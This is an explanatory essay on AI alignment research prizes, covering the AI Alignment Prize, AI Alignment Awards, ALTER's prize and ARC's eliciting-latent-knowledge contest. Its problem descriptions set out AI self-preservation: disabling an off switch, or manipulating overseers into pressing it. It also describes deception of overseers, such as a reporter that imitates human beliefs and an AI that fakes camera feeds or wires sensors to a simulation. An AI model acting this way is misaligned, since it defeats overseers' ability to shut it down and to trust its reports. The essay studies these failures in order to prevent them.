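In January 2019 the organisers said that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation had slowed from round to round and the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. Slepnev later said that he had suggested cancelling it. He didn't enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing, even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for changing it. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons within a month. Readers reminded him several times, and one later looked through his posts and couldn't find the write-up. Most of the explanations for the decline therefore come from the discussion under the final announcement.

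Slepnev thought the first two rounds had attracted many people because the prize was new. Entrants may also have had half-finished work to submit. A contest that pays for anything posted within a few months will collect existing drafts first, and later rounds then depend on new work, which takes longer. *Goodhart Taxonomy* and the 67-page paper both fit this pattern, but two cases don't establish it. If it is right, ten or twelve entries may have been the normal level all along. One commenter called the last two rounds a reasonable steady state for the money and prestige on offer.

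Another explanation is that the early winners put newcomers off. One person estimated that about 30 people who wouldn't otherwise have tried alignment research had entered early on, then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. That person had felt the same way in the second round. Others agreed, and one had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners seemed mostly to be people who would have done the work anyway.

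The timing is consistent with amateurs becoming discouraged. Two of the six winners in the first round had no affiliation, and a reader with no background in the field said the prize had spurred them to make a real effort because it suggested that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. In the second round, the top four prizes all went to people at research institutes, universities or DeepMind, and entries then fell sharply. Hofstetter and colleagues also found that losing entrants put less effort into the next contest. But four entry counts are too few to separate discouragement from the loss of novelty. One winner suggested surveying the applicants, which would have helped.

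Lack of prestige is a less convincing reason for the fall in entries, because the prize drew the most entries when it was new and had the least prestige. It did gain some recognition within the field. MIRI's *January 2018 Newsletter* (2018) put the first winners at the top of its research news, and CHAI (2019), an AI safety centre at Berkeley, announced Turner's win on its website. Everitt said the recognition mattered more to him than the money. Slepnev feared that fewer entries would make the prize less prestigious, which would reduce entries further. He thought more prestige was the real solution but didn't know where to get it. Rethink Priorities later suggested recruiting well-known sponsors, such as prominent mathematicians, since large cash prizes seem only weakly linked to a contest's visibility.

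Slepnev also thought the money was too small, and that nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000. This may explain why there were never many serious entries, but not why there were fewer each time. The guaranteed pool doubled after the first round and never fell. The amount paid per entry rose from less than $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, although entrants could not have known this beforehand. One commenter expected the numbers to level off, because each entrant has a better chance when fewer people enter, and asked why the organisers didn't run the prize a little longer to see.

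In the same discussion, one commenter suggested that prizes might work once they together paid enough, often enough, for a productive safety researcher to expect to live on them. Funders would pay whenever someone made an advance that passed a subjective threshold, instead of running rounds.

The AI Alignment Prize was a long way from this. Kosoy won money in each of the first three rounds, which covered about eight months, and received $11,500 in total. The entire prize paid out about $51,000 a year, roughly one modest salary. Supporting ten researchers would have cost at least ten times as much, and more if they needed compensation for the risk of a bad year. Slepnev guessed that offering ten times as much would mostly attract bad entries, but the commenter replied that nobody had tried hard enough to know.

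Another proposal was to split the prize into a conventional award, which would raise the field's prestige, and a continuous prize for people who lacked other funding. The organisers would deduct any salary or grant that a winner had already received for the work. This would stop the money from going mainly to people who already had funding, but newcomers would still have to support themselves until their first win.

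LessWrong's summary page on the prize also lists the organisers' time as a limit. They had to read every entry, and they sent many entrants individual feedback. But judging ten entries takes less time than judging 40, so their workload was probably lightest when they decided to stop. Time may have mattered more by then because the results no longer seemed worth even the reduced work. A paid administrator might have been content to keep running a small contest that was not growing.

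By the end of the discussion, one participant had concluded that a prize for the best work was not the best use of money. Beginners need gradual rewards, they wrote, so a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might do more. Others warned that the field had too few mentors and that money was unlikely to add many, because the people able to mentor were already busy. Kosoy offered to mentor for about four hours a week and asked how to let the right people know.

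## Set problems judged by a panel: the AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023

AI Alignment Awards opened in November 2022. Its organisers set two problems and asked for short essays on either, whereas entrants to the AI Alignment Prize chose their own topics. The organisers mainly wanted entries from people who had never done alignment research. They knew of only a handful of serious attempts at the two problems, and thought that working on these problems would teach newcomers to think like alignment researchers.

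### The two problems

The first problem, goal misgeneralization, came from a 2021 paper by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the agent had no way to learn which one its designers wanted. The contest organisers asked how to prevent or detect such mistakes.

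The shutdown problem came from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. Suppose an AI that runs a factory expects 100 points for finishing the day's work and none if someone presses its off switch. It gains by disabling the switch. If its designers offer it 120 points for being switched off, it gains by getting someone to press the switch, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Giving it exactly 100 points for being switched off removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues studied a design that keeps the two outcomes equal in this way, and found that the agent had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour and might, for example, drop it when rewriting itself.

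Specialists disagreed about what a solution would have to do. The researcher who thought the technical side was mostly solved pointed out that the 2015 paper had shown only that one approach failed, and he listed later papers that he said completed the mathematics. Another reader replied that proving something about a toy model was still far from knowing how to train a real system to allow shutdown.

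Ryan Carey, commenting on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), doubted that corrigibility was quite the right target. People who work on corrigibility usually require the AI not to manipulate its overseer. But an overseer who hasn't been manipulated may still miss a danger and so never order a shutdown. The order could also come while the AI is doing something dangerous to interrupt, such as juggling dynamite. Carey and his co-authors therefore wanted the AI to be obedient and cautious, and the overseer to stay vigilant. For each earlier corrigibility algorithm, they had found a case where the AI would behave unsafely.

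If Carey is right, a contest on the older version of the problem could reward good answers to a slightly wrong question. The organisers had some protection against this because they also paid for better definitions.

### From 500 words to a prize

Open Philanthropy gave the contest $75,000 over a year and a half. The grant description mentions only the shutdown problem. Open Philanthropy changed the amount in January 2024, after the contest had ended, so the organisers may have had a different amount of funding when they advertised prizes of up to $100,000.

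Entrants first sent 500 words. If there were many entries, about ten undergraduate and graduate students would screen them and pass the better ones to four senior judges. These were Langosco, Soares, Wentworth and Richard Ngo of OpenAI. The organisers would often ask promising entrants for a longer version. They wanted people to get feedback on an idea before spending weeks on proofs or experiments. Starting with a short entry also reduced the unpaid work each entrant risked.

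The organisers didn't explain this very clearly at first. The corrigibility researcher who had questioned the problem thought the awards were a 500-word essay contest judged by students, and warned that calling them a research contest might offend actual researchers. He found them much less strange once the organisers described the later stage. Another reader noticed that the official rules allowed one entry per problem while the website allowed several, because the organisers had posted an old version of the rules by mistake.

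The contest closed on 1 May 2023, after an extension, with 118 entries, more than twice as many as the AI Alignment Prize received in any round. The organisers gave five honourable mentions of $1,000 each and seven larger prizes.

| Winner | Problem | Award | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | Shutdown | $16,000 | Two theorems and a proposed solution |
| Maximilian Snyder | Shutdown | $11,000 | A proof that two attractive conditions conflict |
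| Thane Ruthenis | Goal misgeneralization | $11,000 | A mathematical account of how training instils a related goal instead of the intended one |
| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen | Shutdown | $6,000 | Tests of model behaviour, written by language models |
| Elliot Nelson | Shutdown | $6,000 | A way to make an agent value being shut down and corrected |
| Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa | Goal misgeneralization | $6,000 | A method for checking an agent through simpler versions of its workings |
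| Paul de Font-Reaulx | Goal misgeneralization | $5,000 | An account of human values that might make them easier to predict |

The awards totaled $66,000, or about $560 per entry. At $50 an hour, that covers 11 hours of work on each entry, which is a reasonable return on 500 words but a poor one on the full papers that several winners had written.

### What the judges praised and doubted

Thornley's theorems generalise the results in the 2015 paper. Roughly, they imply that the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its shutdown. This holds only if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, so Thornley looked for one that a safe agent need not meet.

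Thornley proposes giving up completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them, in which case a tiny bonus added to one will make the agent prefer it. People often aren't like this. Someone who can't decide between a holiday in the mountains and one by the sea may still be undecided when the seaside hotel adds a free lunch. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and he wants agents to have one between any two futures in which shutdown comes at different times. Such an agent would still try to do well before a shutdown at noon or at five o'clock, but it would have no preference between those two futures, even if it could get a little more done by five. It should therefore not give anything up to change the time of shutdown.

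To train this, Thornley would place the agent in the same situation many times and reward it for choosing the different shutdown times about equally often. He admitted that the method was speculative and that the agent might lose its preferential gaps as it became more capable. Soares praised him for breaking the problem into smaller assumptions and asking which could be given up. Soares wanted a much shorter version and a deeper look at what happens when an agent's preferences violate the usual axioms, but called the work "a great start".

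Snyder's entry was narrower. He considered an agent that pursues some score and should not care whether a particular event, such as its own shutdown, happens. Two conditions seem sensible:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher average score.
- If one action scores higher than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, the agent prefers that action. The chance of shutdown makes no difference.

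Snyder proved that no agent can always satisfy both without going round in a circle. These invented numbers produce one:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown, so the agent prefers A to B by the first condition. It prefers B to C by the second condition, since B scores one point more in either case. It prefers C to D by the first condition and D to A by the second, so its preferences form a cycle.

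The proof leaves room for a solution to the shutdown problem, but any solution has to give up at least one of the conditions. Soares expected the proof to be a useful tool for that reason. Anyone with a new proposal can be asked which condition it breaks and why that is acceptable.

The judges were less convinced by the entries on goal misgeneralization. Ruthenis argued that training tends to instil something that leads to the intended goal instead of the goal itself. For example, evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, and produced people who love their children. He thought the goal a system picks up may also depend on the goals it already has, so it might be possible to predict the outcome only one step at a time. Wentworth thought the entry showed an unusually strong grasp of this part of the problem, but wrote that the proposal "isn't particularly promising". Ruthenis had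 said much the same, and still received $11,000. That makes sense if the aim is to find people who understand a hard problem.

De Font-Reaulx noted that people can often guess each other's preferences, even about things nobody has considered before. He thought this was because values have a structure: people want one thing because they believe it leads to another. An AI that learned this structure might be able to predict what people want in new situations. Wentworth found the idea interesting and new to him, but saw little technical development. A reader then pointed out that Yoav Shoham had already done some work on a similar formalism. The entry may still have deserved its prize, but a panel of four will miss some earlier work, especially when an entry draws on several fields.

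Nelson proposed making shutdown valuable to the agent. After a shutdown, its overseers would correct its beliefs about what it should be doing and perhaps put it back to work. An agent unsure of its true objective might then prefer to be shut down, because the corrected version would do better. Ngo liked the attempt to formalise the incentives of an agent that expects modification, but noted that the proposal would probably require a way to find out what a powerful model believes, which is close to ELK, another hard problem.

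Ngo called Oitavén de Sousa's entry rough, with ideas that might be promising after further work. The entry from Perez and his colleagues was much more concrete. They had language models write 154 sets of test questions, and used them to find, among other things, that one common kind of training made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Ngo thought the individual tests were limited but supplied useful data. The team had published the paper in December 2022, within weeks of the contest's opening, so they had almost certainly started the work before then. Perez had also advised the contest, and the organisers gave the money only to his three teammates.

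### The dispute over the panel

When the contest opened, one commenter called it a great idea aimed at two core problems but thought the panel would look very odd to machine learning researchers. After a quick look at the four judges' publications, he counted only one first-author paper at a top machine learning conference among them. An outsider might conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend but could not find one senior researcher who took its ideas seriously.

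Sam Bowman, a machine learning researcher, agreed. He expected the judging to be fair, but thought a large sum, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle would together look suspect to established researchers. In his view, the damage to the field's reputation could cancel out much of the benefit of any good entries.

Bowman was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. He thought it had some of the same problems to a lesser degree. Its organisers could measure part of what they wanted by running each task on models of different sizes. They also had a larger and more varied panel, and reviewers from outside it.

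The organisers of AI Alignment Awards replied that few people had thought about either problem in depth, and that they had chosen judges who understood both, including Langosco and Soares, who had led the papers behind them. They said that several machine learning researchers had given feedback before the launch and none had called the panel extremely weird, and that the contest was not mainly for established researchers. They agreed that precise criteria and a diverse panel were better, other things being equal, but thought the two problems were still too loosely defined to judge by precise criteria.

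The first commenter was not persuaded. He guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react badly to the list of judges, and said he had raised the point partly because it seemed easy to fix.

In their reply, the organisers defended the subjective criteria well but the panel less well. If no rule can settle which entry is best, the result depends more on who the judges are, so there is more reason to include people with different views. In a related complaint, the corrigibility researcher associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment, which he called a minority view even within AI safety. He wondered how less radical proposals would fare, and volunteered to join the panel.

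The results give only a little evidence on this. An empirical paper with no revolutionary ambitions won $6,000, although Ngo wrote the published comment on it. Soares commented on the two highest awards for the shutdown problem, and both went to theoretical work that continued his own line of research. This could be bias, or the person who posed the problem may have been best placed to recognise progress on it. The organisers published only one judge's comment per winner, so readers can't see whether the other judges agreed. Publishing each judge's scores, or a sample of comments on losing entries with the entrants' permission, would have made the charge of bias easier to check.

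### A prize for one research agenda

ALTER's 2023 prize had a much narrower purpose. Entrants had to make a substantial contribution to the mathematical theory of a listed topic within the learning-theoretic agenda. The announcement gave examples of known results that would have counted as substantial when they were new. Anyone unsure whether an idea qualified could send in a proposal for comments before doing the work.

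The organiser would pick three finalists, and four judges would each score them from 0 to 4. Nobody would get the main prize unless a finalist scored at least 12 out of 16. A finalist who got 0 from one judge could win only if the other three all gave 4. The threshold made it hard for one enthusiastic judge to push an entry through. It also gave the funder a clear way to keep the money if the entries were weak, though ALTER said it would not publish the scores.

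The organiser, ALTER, held the contest mainly to hire people. It would consider interested winners for a research job, and it promised no mentoring because it wanted people who could work with little guidance. Having few judges is less of a problem here, since the judges also know what sort of colleague they need. But entrants have to learn a difficult agenda first, and a losing entry may be worth little to an employer who doesn't work on that agenda.

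### How often experts agree

Both schemes relied on experts to recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI safety researchers agree about which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, three for each of 45 questions, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each set of three, scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

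Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

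Discussion did not help overall. It helped only when researchers said afterwards that they were strongly confident, which they did in less than a fifth of the comparisons. Agreement rose further when one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other. After applying both filters and limiting how often any proposal could appear, Baig and colleagues had 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on these pairs. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

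The 77% agreement rate is for cases where an expert was sure and saw a wide gap. The researchers hardly agreed at all on an ordinary pair of proposals. If judging alignment essays is similar, a panel can probably tell a very good entry from a poor one, but its choice between two decent entries will be close to arbitrary. The difference in quality implied by awarding Nelson $6,000 and de Font-Reaulx $5,000 seems too small for most judges to detect reliably. Equal prizes for every entry above a high bar would be easier to defend.

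Recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time, clearer writing and a literature search could fix most of these. But more careful reading won't resolve the disagreements that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations (23%), or from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success (21%).

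The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, by the calculation of a commenter on *TASTE*, who thought this was too little for a considered opinion. This is a fair objection to treating the results as the limit of expert judgement, since senior judges with a few finalists can spend hours on each. The students screening 500-word entries may have been closer to the position of the ten researchers, though it is easier to reject clearly weak entries than to rank good ones. Entries on the shutdown problem were also mostly theory, whereas the proposals in the study were for experiments, and agreement could be higher or lower for theory.

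High agreement would not prove that the judges were right, either. Four judges who share assumptions about which approaches can work may agree more than a mixed panel would, and all be wrong. Choosing judges only to raise agreement would produce the kind of panel that Bowman worried about.

AI models are not yet a good substitute. The best one that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answer on 60% of the pairs, and most of the others were close to chance. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The comparison with humans was also somewhat unfair, because the researchers who set the standard had discussed the proposals and the models had not. One author accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although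 they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The models' mistakes matter particularly for a contest with set problems, where entries answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. An organiser using a model to screen entries could also hide the question, but 18 pairs are too few to rely on, and a model that can't see the question may miss that an entry doesn't address it.

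## Winning by surviving known counterexamples: the rules of ARC's 2022 prize

Judges who can't reliably rank two decent essays may still be able to tell whether an entry meets a stated condition. ARC's 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge used such a condition. To win, a training method had to handle a published list of situations in which earlier ideas had failed, but it did not have to solve the problem.

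### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets the problem of the faked camera feed in an imaginary vault, where an AI runs the sensors and machinery that protect a diamond from thieves. The AI is built around a predictor, which uses the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions to forecast what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many series of actions and carries out one whose forecast looks good to the owner.

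The owner can watch the forecast but can't understand most of the plans behind it. A plan that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens can look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, but a clever enough plan might fool them all. Christiano and colleagues also thought it unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

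ARC would rather get the information from the predictor. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond because a thief has covered the lens with a picture, something in its calculations must represent the picture. So ARC adds a reporter, a second part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

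The reporter has to learn from questions whose answers people know. The owner could let a much weaker AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter whenever it gives the same answer as a human observer. The owner hopes the reporter will keep answering truthfully once the plans become too complicated for people to follow. But this training could produce either a direct translator, which reports what the predictor knows, or a human simulator, which reports what a person looking at the same footage would believe.

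| Situation | Diamond there? | Human observer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft, in training | No | No | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering, in training | No | No | No | No |
| Perfect fake, after training | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters match the human's answer in all three training situations, so the honest one scores no higher than the other. Adding the perfect fake to the training data would make things worse, because the observer would label it "yes", giving the human simulator four out of four and the direct translator only three.

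Christiano and colleagues make the two reporters more precise by supposing that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". A direct translator looks through all the points, finds the diamond and sets the human's variable to match. A human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast footage, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

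Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that real AI systems are messier than this, but they argue that a good training method shouldn't fail just because a predictor happens to reason this way.

### How the builder and the breaker play

ARC's researchers test ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a world in which it might fail, and the builder explains how the hoped-for reporter would behave there. The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs another story; otherwise, the builder needs another method.

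To win, the breaker needs a case where the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. It would count if the model correctly predicted that a fake would replace the diamond, but still said the diamond was in the room.

The first method Christiano and colleagues describe is training on easy questions, which fails because of the human simulator. Next, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, but an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong and is penalized.

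The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator but fails later, when the AI finds an attack that relies on physics no human knows, such as an odd property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

The builder then gives people AI assistants to help them discover the missing science. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work well. But they also want a method that needs only a little more computing power than training the AI without it, since otherwise developers may choose the cheaper, unsafe version. The breaker can therefore suppose that ordinary training acquires knowledge with less computing power than any process people can follow. For example, training a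 model to predict how proteins fold might take far less computing power than training one that can also explain why.

In a last attempt to get better data, the builder searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The breaker answers that the best picture may contain no diamonds or robbers. A person who adopted it could forecast the footage perfectly and still not know how to label it.

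Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough, and that training also had to favour the direct translator based on its internal workings. ARC gave entrants the same advice and warned that it would hold methods based only on a model's behaviour to a higher standard.

### The winning condition

To win, an entrant had to specify a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had already described, so that a breaker would have to add something new about the situation to make the strategy fail. The entrant still won if ARC thought of such a counterexample an hour after reading the entry.

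The list had nine features, and a strategy had to work even if all nine held at once. Several of them block an obvious way of telling the two reporters apart. For example, since both get the same score, a designer might add a penalty for complexity to favour the honest reporter, but the penalty could favour the human simulator instead. In ARC's hard case, the predictor's concepts may differ so much from human ones that translating between them takes an enormously complicated program, while the human's own picture of the world is much simpler.

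A penalty for slowness has a similar problem. In the hard case, each human concept depends on a fixed share of the predictor's variables, and the breaker can make the predictor as large as they like. If the share is 1%, the direct translator has to consult 10,000 variables in a predictor with a million, and 10 million in a predictor with a billion. Imitating a human's conclusions can take little computation however large the predictor is. ARC assumed that the person asking the questions couldn't think of any that would make human simulation slow, but it did not rule out that the algorithm's designer might find a trick for generating them.

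Another idea is to look at which part of the predictor's calculation the reporter uses. A human simulator needs the prediction of what the camera will show, whereas an honest reporter could use earlier steps, where the predictor computes what is happening in the room. In some situations in the hard case, a model can compute what a person will believe before it can compute what is true, so a rule that favours early steps may also pick the wrong reporter.

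The last three features concern tampering. It may look innocent from start to finish. Later actions may never expose it, because the AI could have disconnected the camera and machinery from the world and connected them to a convincing simulation. It may also have nothing in common, as far as people can see, with the tampering they can catch, so a method that learns from clumsy tampering and relies on the lesson carrying over fails.

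ARC also described a tactic that works against many proposals, which is to suppose that the model does exactly what its training rewards. An entrant had to explain why the model wouldn't learn to do this, or why the method would work even if the model deliberately chose answers to get the best score.

Entrants could dispute the list itself by arguing that some features were impossible or inconsistent with each other, but showing that a feature would be rare was not enough.

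This condition is much easier to check than "solves alignment" or even "solves ELK". Entrants can check an entry against the list before submitting it, and a judge who rejects an entry can point to the feature that defeats it. Someone still has to decide whether a counterexample is new, since a breaker can often describe the same failure in slightly different terms, and ARC kept the final decision for itself.

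### Prizes, feedback and a growing list

ARC offered $5,000 for any entry that met the condition. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. Prizes in between could go to promising strategies that ARC had already thought of, entries that came with new counterexamples, and entries that clarified the problem in some other way. People could submit several proposals but would not get a separate prize for each.

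Four people had proposed strategies before the contest, and ARC paid them $11,000 in total: $5,000 to David Dalrymple, $3,000 to Ramana Kumar, $2,000 to John Maxwell and $1,000 to Yonadav Shavit. ARC then expanded the list of counterexamples to include those that defeated these strategies, and later entrants had to handle them too.

ARC could lengthen the list during the contest in the same way. If several people sent in similar ideas, it might post a comment describing the idea, with credit, and a counterexample to it. Every later entry had to survive that counterexample too. This saved ARC from paying for the same idea indefinitely, and it let other entrants see what had failed while they could still use the information. But it also rewarded speed, because an idea someone had worked on for a month could be ruled out the day before they sent it in, while a rougher version sent in two weeks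 earlier didn't have to survive the new counterexample.

The uncertain closing date added to this risk at first. ARC planned to judge entries as they came in until the end of January, but said it might stop earlier if it received more than it expected. One reader, who could only work on the problem in spare hours over several weeks, said this made them significantly more hesitant to start. ARC later gave 15 February as the cut-off. A funder who wants careful work from people with other jobs should set a firm closing date from the start.

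Feedback reduced entrants' risk of wasting work. Anyone could email ARC a rough outline, and if its staff had time, they would reply with an assessment, from "this qualifies" to "this definitely doesn't qualify". ARC also promised to try to answer every clarifying question in public, however basic. ALTER later offered to comment on proposals before people did the work, but ARC could give a firmer answer because its condition for winning was more definite.

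Working in public makes credit harder to divide. In the discussion under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one of the four early winners wrote that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested passing on 25% of his prize, based on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds nothing if he joins first, because the winner isn't there to have the idea, and he raises the chance of the idea from 50% to 100% if he joins second, so his average contribution is 25%. Few winners will do this calculation, so a contest that depends on public discussion may need to set aside money for people whose comments help others win.

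### Teaching and hiring

ARC wanted to help newcomers understand the problem and to teach them its research method. It thought that trying to solve ELK in the worst case was a good way to "get into ARC's headspace". Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote at the time that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. The organisation was about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Xu. According to Karnofsky, it worried that suitable people were ruling themselves out because they overestimated the experience they needed.

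He also urged people with no interest in a job there to try it, because they needed little background reading, could copy the pattern of earlier moves, and had to make only one move of their own. But he warned that the document was dense and that most people would probably spend over half their time trying to understand the rules.

These aims help explain why ARC would pay for a strategy it had already considered and knew how to break. ARC was a small team looking for colleagues, and someone who independently reached the same idea, and got it past the whole list of counterexamples, had shown that they could do the work. A funder who only wanted a solution would have little reason to pay for such a strategy.

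In 2026, when announcing a computer-scored contest, ARC wrote that its earlier prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". It didn't say which description applied to which prize. ELK was the focus of ARC's research in 2022, so "more pedagogical" most naturally describes that year's contest. "Less central" may refer to a 2023 prize for two problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Nobody fully solved either one, and ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial prizes of $500 each. The 2026 remark fits what ARC wrote while the 2022 contest was open, which suggests it wasn't just an excuse made afterwards.

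### The dispute over the worst case

ARC rejects a strategy as soon as it finds one possible world in which the strategy fails, however unlikely that world is. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for this. A method that depends on people outsmarting an AI may stop working soon after AI passes human ability, with little warning and little time to find another. Research may also go faster, because a breaker can describe a simple failure on paper in an afternoon, while experiments on real models take much longer. They hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem was hard.

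Soon after the contest, someone asked how ARC saw the problem. Xu replied that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not revealed a core obstruction. He thought a solution to the entire problem, in the worst case, was still plausible, and put the chance at "maybe 1/3rd". He didn't expect ARC to settle for an easier version until it found a counterexample that seemed like a fundamental reason the original was impossible, or went a long time without tangible progress.

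A commenter called it a mistake to require that a method work for every possible model. Many different models fit the same training data equally well, so a method has to assume something about a model's structure to pick out the right one. No useful assumption will hold for every possible model, so the requirement excludes the methods most likely to work on the models people actually build.

During the contest, for example, a reader suggested rewarding the AI for thinking in concepts that people can understand. Someone replied that this would probably make the AI worse at prediction, so a developer who skipped the step could build a better one. The respondent conceded that the idea might work in practice if the loss was small and developers agreed to accept it, but said ARC wasn't looking for that kind of solution.

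Another critic objected to the game more generally, arguing that the breaker keeps adding speculative dangers and the builder has to design around all of them, until both are exploring a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" that has little to do with the real problem. Abram Demski is more favourable in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He regards the game as close to ordinary philosophical method and finds it more fruitful to treat it as cooperative, since both players want to find out what works.

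Xu's estimate of a one-in-three chance of completely solving a central problem would justify a lot of effort by two researchers, and even a failure might show why the problem is hard. But the objection is stronger against a contest, because the organisers' standard limits what many other people work on. Someone whose method was safe for most plausible networks, but not for all imaginable ones, would have had little reason to enter.

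A contest could keep most of the advantages of ARC's rule and still admit such methods. Each entrant would state what they assume about the network, and the breaker would have to find a failure that could occur even if the assumption were true. Researchers could then test whether real networks satisfy the assumption. The organisers would need to reject assumptions that amount to assuming the AI is honest, which would require some of the judgement that ARC's list avoided.

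### A tournament of builders and breakers

In a discussion about offering a large prize for solving alignment, one commenter proposed turning ARC's exchange into a tournament. People would sign up as builders, breakers or judges. In each round, a builder would propose a way to make advanced AI safe, a breaker would try to show that it fails, and a judge would moderate. Judges would separately rank the builders and the breakers they had watched. The best of each would advance and eventually win prizes.

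A builder who faces a weak breaker could look better than they are. To prevent this, a judge could watch two builders each face the same two breakers, which makes four discussions. With 32 builders, the first round would need 64 discussions, or 64 hours of judging if each lasts an hour, ideally by people who understand alignment well. The commenter wanted leading researchers to judge the later rounds and suggested paying judges in cash.

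The commenter proposed a tournament mainly because there was too little criticism. They had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their view, and no one took up the offer. They suspected that status was the reason. Whoever solves alignment will be famous, but someone who refutes a bad proposal mostly annoys its author and gets little credit, because people expect most proposals to fail. ARC's contest did little to change this. It could pay for new counterexamples, but ARC's own staff did most of the work of breaking proposals. A tournament would pay people specifically for breaking proposals and spread the work among more of them.

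A reader with experience of security exercises liked the idea but doubted that it would produce deep insights. They had found that such exercises worked best when each side spent a long time preparing, and that the discussion afterwards was at least as valuable as the contest. They also pointed out that the security field already uses public rankings and bounties to reward people who find flaws. A funder could copy this more cheaply by offering a bounty for breaking one proposal and raising the bounty until somebody succeeds.

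The same reader worried that breakers might run out of ideas and that everyone would take this as a win for the builders. The reader suggested letting breakers describe a possible failure vaguely, which would at least give builders something to work on. This would also make judging harder, since judges would have to decide whether a vague worry was a real flaw.

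## What ARC's 2022 prize drew and how entries were judged

ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) drew 197 proposals in January and February 2022. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

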